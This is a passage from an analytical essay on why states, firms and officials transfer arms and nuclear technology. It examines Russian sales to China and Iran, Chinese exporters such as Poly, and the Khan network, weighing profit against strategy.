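Strategy may still have played a part. Brooks and Wohlforth define soft balancing as action that a state would not take if the United States were less powerful. This is the usual test of a cause, but it misses the role of rivalry in a sale that either money or rivalry alone would have prompted. Identifying such a sale also requires knowing whether Russia would have armed China without being paid, and the evidence on that is less direct.

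The best evidence is that Russia kept some of its most advanced technology from China and tended to sell better aircraft and missiles to India, with which it also signed deeper agreements on joint design and production. Russian officials cited this when critics at home accused them of endangering the country. If Moscow had mainly wanted to weaken the United States, it would have favoured China, which was preparing for a possible conflict with American forces. Many Russian analysts saw India as a hedge against China. The preference for India suggests that E, the harm Russia expected from a stronger China, was larger than any strategic gain.

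### Arming a neighbour

Donaldson and Donaldson ask why Russia sold modern weapons to China, a rising power on its border that it had fought a generation earlier. In the formula, Russia was accepting a large E for a modest R.

Some Russians saw the danger China posed. Population density was about ten times higher on the Chinese side of the border than on the Russian side. China had turned down a Russian request to make the border treaties permanent, insisting on a renewal clause for 2010. In 1995 Defence Minister Pavel Grachev declared that China posed no threat, but eighteen months later his successor, Igor Rodionov, put China on a list of potential enemies. The foreign ministry quickly corrected him.

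Donaldson and Donaldson propose that Russia sold weapons to China because of its own decline, its domestic politics, and its sense of itself as a great power that others must not ignore. They reject the usual explanation, that two weaker powers were combining against a stronger one. The treaty Russia and China signed in July 2001 contained only vague military commitments, and both governments kept trying to improve relations with Washington. The weapons did more to strengthen China than to protect Russia from anything the United States was likely to do.

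Domestic politics mostly explains why Russia made the sales. A government may treat economic collapse as its most urgent threat and accept a distant foreign danger to deal with it. The people who gained from the sales were also not the ones who would have to face a stronger China. Officials representing the defence factories, especially in the Russian Far East, overrode worries within the military. Some of the money never reached the factories. According to one account that Donaldson and Donaldson cite, senior aides to President Boris Yeltsin diverted part of it to foreign bank accounts, some of which helped pay for his 1996 re-election campaign.

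If that is right, E was close to zero in the seller's calculation, even though it was large for Russia as a whole. This makes the case less puzzling and closer to that of the machine-tool company that sells because its country bears the harm.

Grachev also argued that if Russia did not sell, some other country would. This is the competition among suppliers that Gheorghe describes, and it would lower E if it were true. But Western governments were reluctant to sell technology along with weapons, and China bought little from anyone except Russia and Israel, so Russia had few competitors and the argument was weak.

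Identity is the weakest of the three causes because it is compatible with almost any decision. Wounded pride might lead Russia either to defy Washington by arming China or to court Washington as an equal, and Russia did both in different years. Donaldson and Donaldson rightly caution that their explanation is based on a single case.

### A reactor for Iran

The technology Russia supplied to Iran was more politically sensitive than what it sold to China, but less technically sensitive. Russia agreed to build a power reactor at Bushehr. Kroenig leaves this type of transfer off his list, so his shared-enemy condition doesn't directly apply to it. Russia also sold Iran large amounts of conventional weaponry, making Iran its third-largest arms customer after China and India.

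Brooks and Wohlforth put the value of the reactor contract at up to $1 billion. Supporters of the deals claimed the whole relationship could be worth more than $8 billion and bring orders to over 300 Russian companies, though they had reason to exaggerate. Russian demand for nuclear technology had dried up, and foreign sales sustained about half of the atomic energy ministry's activities. Viktor Mikhailov, the minister when the deal began, later said that Russia had only its scientific and technical potential to offer on world markets. Iran also paid in cash, unlike many of Moscow's old customers.

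Russia's response when the risks became clearer is more informative than the contract values. In 2002 and 2003, evidence emerged of Iran's weapons-related work, which relied on the Khan network and Iran's own efforts rather than the Russian project. Russia then pressed Iran to accept stricter inspections and obtained its agreement to return the reactor's used fuel, from which Iran could otherwise have extracted plutonium, but did not cancel the contract. President Vladimir Putin complained that others were using the proliferation issue to force Russian companies out of the Iranian market.

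Russia's request that Iran return the fuel looks like a seller trying to keep a customer while reducing the harm. A supplier that wanted Iran to have a bomb in order to tie down the United States would have had no reason to ask for the fuel back. The request is good evidence that strategy alone would not have produced the sale.

Brooks and Wohlforth go further and say there is no basis for thinking that soft balancing played any role, which is harder to establish. They acknowledge that Russian help supported Iran against American pressure for nearly a decade, and a government can welcome such a side effect without being willing to sacrifice much for it.

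Donaldson and Donaldson describe a 1995 agreement that comes close to an experiment on Russia's motive for the arms sales. Vice President Al Gore and Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin agreed that Russia would stop signing new arms contracts with Iran, and in return the United States would let Russia earn hard currency by launching Western space missions. The halt lasted, at least formally, for five years. Russia should not have accepted this trade if it had been arming Iran mainly to weaken the United States.

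The arms manufacturers, however, earned nothing from the launches. They estimated their lost sales at $4 billion and kept lobbying the Kremlin to cancel the deal. When the American press revealed it during the 2000 US presidential election, Moscow cited the breach of confidentiality and withdrew. The leak may have been a pretext, and by then Russia also had a new president. Either way, paying a government to forgo sales works badly if the payment does not reach the firms that want to sell.

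### Politics or profit under Putin

Most of this evidence dates from a period when Russia was poor. *Russian Arms Sales in the Age of Putin* (Reaves, 2018), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, examines sales to China, India and the Middle East from 2000 to 2017. Reaves concludes that political aims were the stronger motive overall, and that Putin used arms sales to gain influence, balance the United States and restore Russia's reputation as a great power.

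Reaves accepts that money was Russia's main motive for selling to China in the early 2000s. His argument that this changed rests on Russia's declining dependence on arms exports. A study he cites measured that dependence by comparing the value of Russia's arms exports with its spending on weapons for its own forces, and found that it fell by 30 percent a year from 2002 to 2005 and stayed low until 2013. Oil revenue and a reorganised industry had made export earnings less urgent. Yet Russia later sold China its Su-35 fighter and S-400 air-defence system, among the most modern weapons it had, although it had accused China of copying earlier designs.

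Reaves also notes that Turkey had sought the S-400 as early as 2009 and Saudi Arabia in 2010, but China completed its purchase first. If money had been the main motive, he argues, Russia would have sold to whoever could pay soonest. The order of the deals is weak evidence, because negotiations can stall over price, technology sharing or pressure from an ally, and the evidence here shows only that the other two countries were interested. Russia's willingness to risk China copying the system is better evidence, because that risk was a real commercial cost. Even so, the sale could have a commercial explanation, since China was quickly learning to build its own weapons and Russia had fewer and fewer products that China would buy.

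Western sanctions after Russia seized Crimea in 2014 made both Chinese money and Chinese diplomatic support more valuable to Russia, so the two motives are harder to separate. Ruslan Pukhov, who directs a Moscow think tank on the arms trade, told a journalist that any customer with hundreds of millions of dollars to spend mattered, but that the political dialogue made China "doubly important". This is a fair description of a mixed motive, but it does not show whether either reason alone would have been enough for Russia to make the sales.

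Reaves compares Russia's exports to the Middle East with its own military orders. He expects that if the state had been pushing exports to make up for weak demand at home, exports would have risen when domestic orders fell, but the two rose together. But his thesis also says that sales to the region helped to fill the gap left by a smaller military budget after 2014, which is hard to reconcile with that result. Total procurement figures cannot show which factories were short of work either. A tank plant may have been idle while the state spent heavily on submarines.

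Syria provides stronger evidence of a strategic motive. Russia had an allied government to protect there and a naval base at Tartus, its only one outside the former Soviet Union. Money was also involved, since Syrian orders between 2007 and 2013 exceeded $5.1 billion, but Russia later went to war to keep that government in power, so it had more at stake than future sales.

### Disagreements about facts and about words

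Better records could settle some of these disputes. Brooks and Wohlforth describe exports as a lifeline that let Russia preserve a core of arms manufacturing until it could afford to modernise. Donaldson and Donaldson say that the revenue did not go into new investment and that much of it seems to have disappeared into private or political hands. The factories' accounts would show who was right. The answer matters because the whole state might value preserving the industry, but not enriching a few officials.

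Another factual question is whether Russia would risk its commercial interests to please Beijing. Brooks and Wohlforth found that Russia kept its best weapons for India, and Reaves found that it later sold them to China. These findings are compatible because they describe different decades. Brooks and Wohlforth judge political motive by the willingness to accept costs, and by that standard the case for a political motive was stronger in 2015 than in 2005.

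Much of the remaining disagreement is about terminology, so new documents would not settle it. Everyone agrees that the 2001 treaty between Russia and China obliges them to consult if a threat arises but does not oblige either to defend the other. Donaldson and Donaldson call this a weak alliance, because other treaties that people regard as alliances require no more. Brooks and Wohlforth consider it a partnership without any costly commitment to counter American power.

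The term "influence" causes the same difficulty. Reaves finds that Russia sold arms to gain leverage in Beijing, Baghdad or Tehran, and he counts this as part of an effort to balance the United States. Brooks and Wohlforth would count much of it as bargaining or regional security. Reaves himself notes that Iran helps protect Russia's southern borders from disorder and Islamic extremism. Russia would want that protection even if the United States did not exist, so seeking it is not balancing by Brooks and Wohlforth's definition.

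The conclusion about motive depends on how the terms are defined. Selling missiles to Iran so that it can deter an American attack would be a strategic transfer, but selling them to win its cooperation over Caspian Sea oil and gas would not, since Iran's goodwill is a return to the seller, as money is. Reaves's "political" category contains both, so his finding that politics outweighed economics does not establish that strategy outweighed such returns. Brooks and Wohlforth report no empirical support for soft balancing, but they define it narrowly, excluding many political motives.

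### Since the invasion of Ukraine

After its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia became a large buyer of military goods as well as a seller. It needed drones, shells and electronic components faster than it could make them, and three countries already at odds with the United States could supply them.

Iran supplied Russia with Shahed attack drones and then the means to produce them at Alabuga, an industrial zone in the Russian region of Tatarstan. Documents that hackers published in early 2024 appear to show a deal worth about $1.75 billion for 6,000 drones, plus the technology and equipment to make them. Iran first asked for $375,000 a drone and settled for $193,000 each if Russia bought 6,000. Russia apparently paid in part with gold bars, about two tonnes of them in one transfer. Iran also wanted aircraft. It received Russian Yak-130 training jets in 2023 and said that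 year that it had agreed to buy Su-35 fighters, but none of the fighters had visibly arrived when Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025.

North Korea's exchange with Russia was closer to barter. A monitoring team set up by the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries reported in May 2025 that North Korea had sent Russia up to nine million artillery and rocket rounds in 2024 and at least 100 ballistic missiles during the war. It also sent thousands of soldiers. The team found that Russia had supplied North Korea with air-defence equipment, electronic jamming gear and more refined oil than United Nations sanctions allow.

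China has been Russia's main source of parts. American officials estimated in April 2024 that China had provided about 90 percent of Russia's imported microelectronics in 2023, mostly dual-use goods. Russia still sends military technology to China. Leaked contracts that the Royal United Services Institute, a British research centre, analysed in 2025 describe a Russian agreement to equip and train a Chinese airborne battalion for more than $500 million.

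Russia supplies North Korea with air defences in exchange for shells it needs for its own war, and would presumably do so even if it had no interest in making North Korea a greater problem for the United States. R in the formula is then the ammunition Russia receives. Calling the transfer "profit-driven" sounds odd, but the logic is the same as with cash, and so is the remedy, because Russia would have less reason to trade away technology if the war ended.

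Russia's expected punishment, pC, has also fallen. In the 1990s Russia had loans, launch contracts and its relationship with the West to lose, and Brooks and Wohlforth's test depended on whether it would risk them. By 2023 Western governments had already imposed most of the sanctions they were willing to impose, so Russia could transfer more to Iran and North Korea even if it cared no more than before about weakening the United States. Exchanges have grown since 2022, but that growth alone does not show a common strategy.

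Two statements of intent go further than the usual speeches about a multipolar world. In June 2024 Russia and North Korea signed a treaty that commits each to help the other if it is attacked, which is a formal alliance and so goes beyond soft balancing. In July 2025, according to the *South China Morning Post*, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told the European Union's top diplomat that China could not accept a Russian defeat, because the United States might then turn its full attention to China. Brooks and Wohlforth are right that rhetoric is weak evidence of intent, but a private remark that was bound to annoy China's largest trading partners is stronger evidence than most. If the report is accurate, China values its goods reaching Russia for more than the money Russian buyers pay.

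Analysts in 2025 and 2026 have disagreed about how to interpret these ties. The American intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment for 2025 described cooperation among the four countries as growing but mostly bilateral, with Russia's war in Ukraine as the catalyst. In their accounts of the 2026 war in Iran, the Atlantic Council emphasized commerce, while Rajagopalan emphasized shared opposition to the United States.

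The most useful evidence is again how much each partner is willing to sacrifice for another, which differs from pair to pair. North Korean soldiers have died fighting for Russia. Russia's treaty with Iran, signed in January 2025, contains no promise of mutual defence, and when American bombers struck Iran five months later, neither Russia nor China sent forces to help. The Chinese goods documented in the 2026 war, such as the drone engines on offer and the electronics flown to Tehran, are products that companies sell for money. China may also be glad for Iran to have them, but nothing in the record shows that the shipments required it to make a sacrifice.

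## What if the seller is a company or an official rather than the state?

In Russia the government and the arms factories sometimes wanted different things. In other cases the people who arrange a transfer are even further removed from the people who answer for it. An army trading company sells missiles under a general permission, a scientist sells centrifuges from the laboratory he directs, or a chip smuggler breaks his own government's rules. Economists call the underlying difficulty the principal-agent problem. A principal, here a government, relies on an agent, such as a company or an official, to carry out its policy, but the agent has its own interests and knows more than the principal about what it is doing.

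The machine-tool company from the first section stands to gain 2 from a sale that leaves its government worse off by 3. To prevent the sale, the government has to raise the company's expected punishment by more than 2, which means paying for inspectors, customs officers and prosecutors. This is worthwhile if it costs 2, but if it costs 5, the government is better off tolerating the sale. A minister who collects a private commission may approve the sale even though the country loses by it, and a government that never hears of the sale makes no decision about it.

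A government may fail to stop a transfer because it does not know about it, because enforcement is costly, or because it shares in the proceeds. None of these reasons requires a wish to weaken a third state. Foreign pressure also works less directly, because a threat of sanctions raises pC for the government but affects the company only if the government passes it on.

### How China's arms makers became exporters

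China gave weapons away before it sold them, so its record allows a comparison of the two. Hyer's *China's Arms Merchants* (1992) describes the early transfers as very small and almost always free. Under Mao Zedong, they went to revolutionary movements, new socialist governments, and countries that might side with Beijing against Washington or, later, Moscow. According to Medeiros and Gill's *Chinese Arms Exports* (2000), China began in the mid-1970s to supply more and better weapons to a much wider range of customers, and to charge for them.

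Budget cuts explain much of the change. *Explaining and Influencing Chinese Arms Transfers* (Eikenberry 1995) reports that the military's share of Chinese government spending fell from 17.5 percent in 1979 to 7.4 percent in 1989. The state cut subsidies to the ministries that made weapons and gave factory managers more freedom. Each ministry then set up a company to sell abroad. The army set up companies too, above all Poly Technologies, which belonged to the general staff. Poly employed politically connected officers and could deliver quickly because it drew on army stocks.

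In *Arms Sales Versus Nonproliferation* (Hua, Morgan and Wulf, 1992), Hua Di, who directed a Beijing think tank and was then a visiting fellow at Stanford, describes how one missile came about. In 1980 the Chinese government and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, allowed arms makers to pay for military research with arms exports. The space ministry offered foreign customers satellite launches and anti-aircraft and anti-ship missiles. By the middle of 1984 it had no launch contracts and faced a two-thirds cut in the next year's research money. Its engineers had decided that April to develop a ballistic missile for export, the M-9, and the commission that supervised the defence industry approved the project in December.

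The "M" stood for the English word "missile", whereas the army's own missiles had a Chinese designation. The ministry displayed the M-9 at an arms fair in Beijing in November 1986, two months before it had finished the design. Only after foreigners admired the missile did the Chinese army take an interest and name it the DF-15. Hua was defending China's record before an American audience, and a story about hard-up engineers served that purpose. But his account is specific about the order of events. The agents, short of money, had the idea, and the principal agreed to it seven months later, which is hard to reconcile with a strategic plan from above.

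### Selling to both sides, and to Saudi Arabia

The Iran-Iraq War (1980–1988) gave the new exporters their market. China sold arms to both countries and earned some $8 billion from them during the decade, by Medeiros and Gill's estimate. The two countries accounted for 57 percent of China's arms sales in the 1980s, according to an earlier study cited in Byman and Cliff's *China's Arms Sales* (1999).

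China's arms sales to both Iran and Iraq are hard to explain strategically, because arming each country offset whatever China gained by strengthening the other against it. Byman and Cliff note a Chinese argument that arming both sides produces a stalemate that promotes stability. The argument may be sincere, but any arms dealer could use it to justify selling to both sides. They also say that Beijing saw Iran as a bulwark against Soviet expansion. That would give the Iranian sales a positive B, but it would not explain the sales to Iraq, which bought most of its weapons from the Soviet Union and other rivals of China in the arms trade.

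In 1987 China sold Saudi Arabia about 36 CSS-2 ballistic missiles, with a range of 2,800 kilometres, for an estimated $3 billion to $3.5 billion. According to *China's Military-Owned Businesses*, a US Congressional Research Service report, Poly was probably the seller and the army reportedly earned the same sum. Eikenberry points out that if American military spending was about 25 times China's, an equivalent American sale would have brought in between $75 billion and $87.5 billion.

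When the foreign ministry criticised China's sale of mid-range missiles to Saudi Arabia, Deng Xiaoping, China's leader, reportedly asked the exporters, "How much money did you make?" Medeiros and Gill think profit may have outweighed more basic foreign policy calculations. In public, a Chinese spokesman called the sale "conducive to the stability of the situation" in the Middle East (Los Angeles Times, *China Defends Its Sale of Mid-Range Missiles to Saudis*, 1988).

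Byman and Cliff point out that China gained politically from the deal. Saudi Arabia had recognised the government in Taipei as the government of China, and it switched to Beijing in 1990, apparently in part because of the missile deal. This benefit came from the buyer and did not depend on the missiles weakening anyone, so by the definitions used here it belongs with the money, under R, as Iran's goodwill did in the Russian case.

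### Who kept the money and who gave permission

The best-known study of how these sales worked is a 1991 article by John Lewis, Hua Di and Xue Litai in *International Security*. Drawing on it, Byman and Cliff report that the army and the arms makers kept part of the foreign currency they earned and that the rest went to the Ministry of Finance. Eikenberry thinks the firms and the military most probably kept much of the profit.

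Poly also profited from subsidies. According to Byman and Cliff, it sometimes requisitioned new weapons that the army received at subsidised prices and immediately sold them abroad at market prices. If a tank costs 4 to make, the army pays 2 for it and a foreign buyer pays 5, the army makes 3 but the country makes only 1, because the treasury covered the remaining 2 of the production cost. An agent in that position will want to make many sales that its government would refuse after adding up all the costs.

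The article also reports that Poly obtained approval directly from members of the Central Military Commission, while other exporters had to consult the foreign ministry before selling advanced weapons or selling to sensitive regions. The ministry could take its objections to the top leaders, who sometimes overruled it. By law the premier settled such disputes, but Deng and later Jiang Zemin apparently deferred to Yang Shangkun while he was first vice chairman of the commission.

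Yang may not have been a neutral judge. *China* (1992), an opinion piece by Steven Mosher in the American magazine Reason, lists Yang's son-in-law among Poly's officials in 1989 and names Deng's son-in-law, He Ping, as its head. Mosher also alleges that the ruling families took a healthy percentage of the arms firms' profits, but he offers no accounts to support this, so the family ties are better established than the sums. Poly's other business also looked more like commerce than statecraft. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Seizes Assault Arms as Smuggling by China Is Probed* (1996), the company had come to the United States to make high profits selling weapons such as AK-47 rifles.

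Byman and Cliff argue that Beijing controlled its arms exports. They point out that the most sensitive sales of complete weapons needed approval from China's top leaders, and that its arms makers did not sell to its likely opponents, Vietnam, India and Taiwan. This is convincing evidence of control, but it doesn't show that the leaders had a strategic motive. A government can approve a sale for the money, and it would tell even sellers with no strategic aims to avoid its enemies. Avoiding enemies shows that E mattered, but not whether B did.

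Their conclusion does not extend to dual-use goods. Thousands of Chinese firms exported chemicals, machine tools and electronics, and few had any connection with the military. In the late 1990s the system for checking them was new and weak, so Beijing would probably not have learned of a forbidden sale until after the goods had left.

### The case for strategy

Despite the money involved, Byman and Cliff conclude that strategic factors generally outweighed commercial ones. They examine China's six main customers, as well as Saudi Arabia, and find a political or strategic interest in almost every case.

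| Customer | China's aims, apart from money | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Offset India; during the Cold War, resist the Soviet Union | Sales, some gifts |
| Thailand | Counter Vietnam and Soviet influence | Gifts, then a fraction of the value |
| Myanmar | Complicate India's planning; use naval facilities on the Indian Ocean | Below market price |
| North Korea | Keep it from leaning towards Moscow; later, discourage a war | Unclear whether market or reduced prices |
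| Iran | Resist the Soviet Union; secure oil; gain leverage over Washington | Billions of dollars in the 1980s |
| Iraq | Good relations with an oil producer | Over $5 billion, 1983–89 |
| Saudi Arabia | Diplomatic recognition | $3 billion to $3.5 billion |

The prices are their best evidence. A company trying to make money would not choose to give tanks away, so when China supplied Thailand with free artillery and tanks in 1985, someone above the exporters must have made the decision and borne the cost. The same reasoning applies to the nuclear help to Pakistan described earlier. In 1994 or 1995, a subsidiary of a Chinese state firm sold Pakistan 5,000 ring magnets, which are parts for uranium centrifuges, for only $70,000, so the state was risking American sanctions for a trivial sum. The motives of the subsidiary's managers are harder to know, because $70,000 may have been more attractive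 to them than to the foreign ministry.

Even the gifts do not always clearly serve the strategy. China had been at odds with Vietnam since 1978, but Eikenberry observes that Thailand received large quantities of Chinese weapons only in the late 1980s, when Vietnam's hold on Cambodia was already weakening. He doubts that China regarded the weapons as crucial to its campaign against Vietnam.

Strategy explains most of the customers in the table, but not most of the sales by value. According to Eikenberry's figures for 1984–88, Middle Eastern buyers took $8.3 billion of China's $9.3 billion in arms sales, while South Asia, which includes Pakistan, took $530 million. Dollar totals may understate gifts and discounts, but no plausible correction would close that gap. Byman and Cliff themselves accept that China's interests in the Middle East were primarily economic.

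They also argue that China no longer needed the money by the 1990s. Arms had provided about 7 percent of its export earnings in 1984–87 but less than 1 percent in 1996, by which time its civilian exports had boomed. These figures measure the state's need for revenue and reveal little about the needs of the military and the arms makers, who could still use the foreign currency to buy scarce imports, whatever the national total. Eikenberry's comparison of arms exports with defence spending better reflects their position. In the mid-1980s Chinese arms exports were worth very roughly 7.6 percent of the country's defence spending, about twice the American ratio.

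Earlier writers had treated money as the main motive. Bitzinger (1991), in *Chinese Arms Production and Sales to the Third World*, saw the exports as a way to earn hard currency and obtain foreign technology, both for modernising the army. He wrote just after the boom, while Byman and Cliff wrote after it had collapsed. By then, most of the sales best explained by a commercial motive had disappeared, so those that remained were more likely to have another purpose.

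### Sanctions and inducements

Sellers' responses to pressure are another clue to their motives. The United States pressed China repeatedly about missiles, and China usually gave way on the particular weapon at issue. After Iran used Chinese Silkworm anti-ship missiles against shipping in the Persian Gulf in 1987, Washington delayed easing its restrictions on technology exports to China. In March 1988 Beijing promised not to sell Iran any more Silkworms, but after 1990 it supplied Iran with more advanced anti-ship missiles, the C-801 and C-802.

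The same thing happened with ballistic missiles. China apparently dropped plans to sell the M-9 to Syria and the M-11 to Iran after American and Israeli objections. In 1992 it agreed to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime, under which supplier countries restrict exports of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. That November it sent M-11 components to Pakistan, arguing that the missile's range was only 280 kilometres. The United States replied that the missile could fly further with a lighter warhead. China accepted this in 1994 and seems to have transferred no complete missiles afterwards, but it kept helping Iran and Pakistan make their own.

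Byman and Cliff describe this as a general pattern, in which Beijing stops selling a particular system and provides know-how instead. The pattern fits both a government determined to arm Iran and one that had stopped the visible sales but left its companies to find other business. The principal-agent problem makes these hard to tell apart, because selling whole missiles needed high-level approval but sending a team of technicians might not have. When the United States imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies in 1997 for helping Iran's chemical weapons programme, neither was state-owned, and Washington did not accuse Beijing of knowingly breaking the treaty.

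Inducements worked better when they offered the government something it wanted. In October 1997 China promised to end its nuclear help to Iran, partly because the United States was willing to lift its ban on selling China nuclear power technology. China may also have been swayed by American warnings that instability in the Gulf would threaten its own oil supplies.

Hua thought that China would accept limits on all arms sales if it had other ways to earn hard currency. The space ministry had tried one of them, selling satellite launches, before it developed the M-9 missile. When the United States restricted cooperation on launches in 1991, it therefore hurt the industry that built the missiles. Russia's 1995 bargain over Iran, by contrast, rewarded space firms while arms manufacturers bore the losses. A government has less persuading to do when the organisation that profits from a forbidden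 sale also loses from the sanction.

Pressure could also backfire. Hua warned that sanctions might politicise the trade, leading an angry China to export missiles out of defiance rather than for money. Something like this happened in 1992, when Washington announced the sale of F-16 fighters to Taiwan and China revived the plan to sell M-11s to Iran. Engineers had designed the missile to earn hard currency, but selling it had become a way to put pressure on the United States. The transfer would have been partly strategic, although the seller still wanted to profit.

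By Medeiros and Gill's figures, Chinese arms deliveries fell from $2 billion in 1990 to $500 million in 1998. Sanctions contributed, but the main reason was that buyers wanted more advanced weapons than China could offer. China issued its first public regulations on military exports in 1997, but they did not list the items they covered, and a reorganisation in 1998 abolished the office that was supposed to enforce them. The government also ordered the army out of business. Medeiros and Gill were unsure whether the newly independent companies would sell illegally to replace lost income or find it harder to do so without their old military connections.

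### What the Khan network sold, and for how much

Chinese companies mostly sold with their government's permission, but the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan may have sold without his. Khan had worked in the Dutch centrifuge industry, and he used designs he stole from it to build Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme. He assembled a network of middlemen and workshops in several countries to equip the programme, and in the late 1980s the network began selling as well as buying.

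The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, summarised the Khan network's dealings after a discussion between Kroenig and David Albright, an expert on nuclear smuggling. In 1987 Khan offered Iran 2,000 P-1 centrifuges, Pakistan's first-generation model, but Iran bought only a few. In the 1990s he sold Libya a plant with 6,000 centrifuges, a factory to make more, and a nuclear weapon design. North Korea received centrifuge designs, parts and some complete machines. In 1989 Gotthard Lerch, an associate of Khan's, offered centrifuge designs to South Africa, whose apartheid government thought the price too high.

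Evidence about the prices is patchy. Libya is estimated to have paid around $100 million. Khan's business partner in Dubai told Malaysian police that Iran had paid about $3 million for two containers of used centrifuge parts in the mid-1990s, in cash delivered in two briefcases. North Korea may have paid in missiles. Wolfsthal (2004), in *Keeping a Nuke Peddler in Line*, notes that Pakistan had obtained intermediate-range missiles from North Korea and that nobody could explain how a government so short of cash had afforded them. North Korea may also have paid bribes. In 2011 the *Washington Post* published a letter, which Khan said a North Korean official had sent him in 1998, describing payments of $3 million to Pakistan's army chief and $500,000 and jewellery to another general. Both men denied the payments, and the letter's authenticity remains disputed.

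### How the network came to light

American officials had suspicions for years. According to Wolfsthal, Washington warned Pakistan about its scientists' foreign contacts roughly two years before the scandal broke, and investigators later alleged that Khan had travelled to North Korea almost a dozen times. In 2003 international inspectors found enrichment equipment in Iran identical to Pakistan's. That October, German and Italian authorities diverted a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, to an Italian port and found centrifuge parts from Malaysia on their way to Libya. In December Libya gave up its weapons programme and began to show outsiders what it had bought.

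On 4 February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television and said that he had acted without his government's authority. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. The pardon is grounds for suspicion but does not prove that the government was involved, because a government may protect even an agent who acted alone if punishing him would be damaging enough. Khan was a national hero, and a trial could have embarrassed careless officials as well as any guilty ones.

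### Private business

The first reading of the affair is that money motivated Khan and his partners. Albright describes a loose organisation with no real hierarchy, whose members mostly wanted profit. Most of the companies that made parts for it did not know what the parts were for. The customers also had too little in common to suggest a single foreign policy. The offer to South Africa is especially hard to explain as a Pakistani attempt to strengthen an enemy's enemy, and it failed over the price.

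Iran was also an odd strategic choice for Pakistan. The two countries share a border, so an Iranian bomb would have given Pakistan another nuclear neighbour, and they backed opposing sides in Afghanistan during the 1990s. On Kroenig's account, a state should be careful about arming a country on its border. A private seller who did not bear the security risk lacked this reason to hold back.

The weakness of this reading is that the authorities would have had to miss a great deal. Centrifuges left the most sensitive laboratory in the country, and its director made repeated trips to North Korea. Wolfsthal argues that the American warning should have made Pakistan more vigilant. According to the Carnegie summary, export controls failed and weak oversight gave the network room to operate. This suggests that the state supervised Khan poorly, but it cannot establish whether Pakistan's leaders were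 unable to watch him or preferred not to.

### State policy

The second reading rests mainly on General Aslam Beg's claim that Pakistan sought to constrain American global influence by empowering America's enemies. If he is right, the transfers were fully strategic. Kroenig takes this view, which is why Pakistan appears among the state suppliers in his data.

Beg's claim may accurately describe his own thinking without reflecting that of the governments before and after him. He led the army from August 1988 to August 1991, so he took command after the first offer to Iran and left years before the transfers to Libya and North Korea, which Kroenig dates to 1997. As a general, he also has some reason to prefer grand strategy as an explanation over corruption or negligence.

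The 1987 offer to Iran is also hard to explain as state policy because Pakistan then depended on American aid and was working with the United States against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Under Kroenig's theory, a state with a superpower patron should hold back from such deals. The aid stopped in 1990, when President George H. W. Bush could not certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (2016). After that, Pakistan had less to lose by angering Washington, so deliberate policy is a more plausible explanation for the transfers to North Korea and Libya than for the original offer to Iran.

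A transfer made as state policy can still be motivated by profit rather than strategy. If Pakistan's leaders traded centrifuges for North Korean missiles, they did it to obtain weapons that could reach Indian cities. Any trouble that a North Korean bomb caused the United States was incidental. Wolfsthal suggests that Iranian cash and oil may have tempted Pakistan in the same way. Both transfers would be profit-driven, like Russia's later trades with North Korea.

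### Different answers for different customers

Pakistan's government has denied authorising any of the transfers. Khan has sometimes said that he had authority for them and at other times that his network acted without his active participation. Neither side has produced proof. Albright judges that the findings of international inspectors and other evidence support a position between these claims. He thinks the centrifuge transfers to North Korea had some kind of higher-level support, while the Libyan sale and most of the Iranian ones did not.

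This explanation fits the payments better than either of the simpler ones. The evidence of official approval is strongest for North Korea, which offered missiles that the state wanted and a private businessman could hardly use. Libya offered money, which anyone could use. The pattern is suggestive, but "higher-level support" could mean a cabinet decision or the consent of one general. If North Korea paid the alleged bribes, even that consent was a private transaction, and the official who gave it was acting for himself rather than the state, as an engineer who sells centrifuges for profit does.

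### What this does to Kroenig's finding

Kroenig counts only help from states, and Pakistan is the supplier in three of his fourteen pairs, so the dispute over whether the state authorised the transfers is directly relevant to his result. According to the Carnegie summary of the discussion with Albright, the Khan network disproved the old assumption that only states could provide such help.

The made-up example from the discussion of his statistics, in which a shared enemy made transfers nine times as frequent, shows roughly how much the answer could change the result. Suppose that the three Pakistani pairs are among the seven of its fourteen transfers that involve a shared enemy. If Khan was a private businessman, those three drop out, four of the remaining eleven transfers involve a shared enemy, and the ratio falls to about five. If Albright is right and only North Korea stays in, five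 of twelve transfers involve a shared enemy and the ratio is about six. Either way, a shared enemy still makes transfers more likely, but the relationship is weaker and rests on fewer cases.

If the state did authorise all three transfers, the statistical results still hold, but their meaning is less clear, because a supplier that shares an enemy with the recipient may still be acting for missiles or cash. Kroenig's test includes the common adversary of Pakistan and North Korea and the transfer between them, but it does not account for the possibility that they were bartering. The data also exclude the failed offer to South Africa because it did not lead to a transfer. Failed offers are some of the best evidence that a seller would deal with anyone.

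Removing the Pakistani cases would help Kroenig in one respect, because it would exclude Libya, the only confirmed recipient of a weapon design whose supplier seemed to want only money. In the two remaining cases, a government gave a design to a country with which it shared an enemy. Treating the Pakistani transfers as private therefore weakens his general finding about enrichment and reprocessing technology but strengthens the narrower claim that states give away bomb designs for strategic reasons.

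The three readings also call for different responses. Threatening Pakistan makes sense if its leaders ordered the sales. Wolfsthal feared that if they had lost control of their scientists, punishment would increase economic pressure, destabilise the country and weaken what control they still had. He instead proposed American help with background checks, polygraph tests and physical security. After 2004 Pakistan did strengthen its export laws and its screening of nuclear staff. A government that had been unable to control its scientists would have done this, but so would one that had approved their sales and wanted to hide it.

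## Why do firms and governments sell to their own rivals?

Khan's customers were not Pakistan's declared enemies, but other sellers supply the state their own government is arming against. A strategic motive is unlikely in such cases, so R must be large, or the seller must give little weight to the harm and the punishment.

### Milling machines for the Soviet Union

During the Cold War the United States, Japan and most of NATO limited their exports to communist countries through a committee in Paris, COCOM. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes it as a gentlemen's agreement. All members had to agree on what to restrict, but each government enforced the restrictions itself, and none could punish another for failing to do so.

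The restricted goods included milling machines that control more than two axes of movement at once. Extra axes let a machine cut the complicated curves of a quiet propeller. According to Wrubel, the Soviet Union wanted such machines after an American naval spy, John Walker, revealed that the US Navy was tracking Soviet submarines by their propeller noise.

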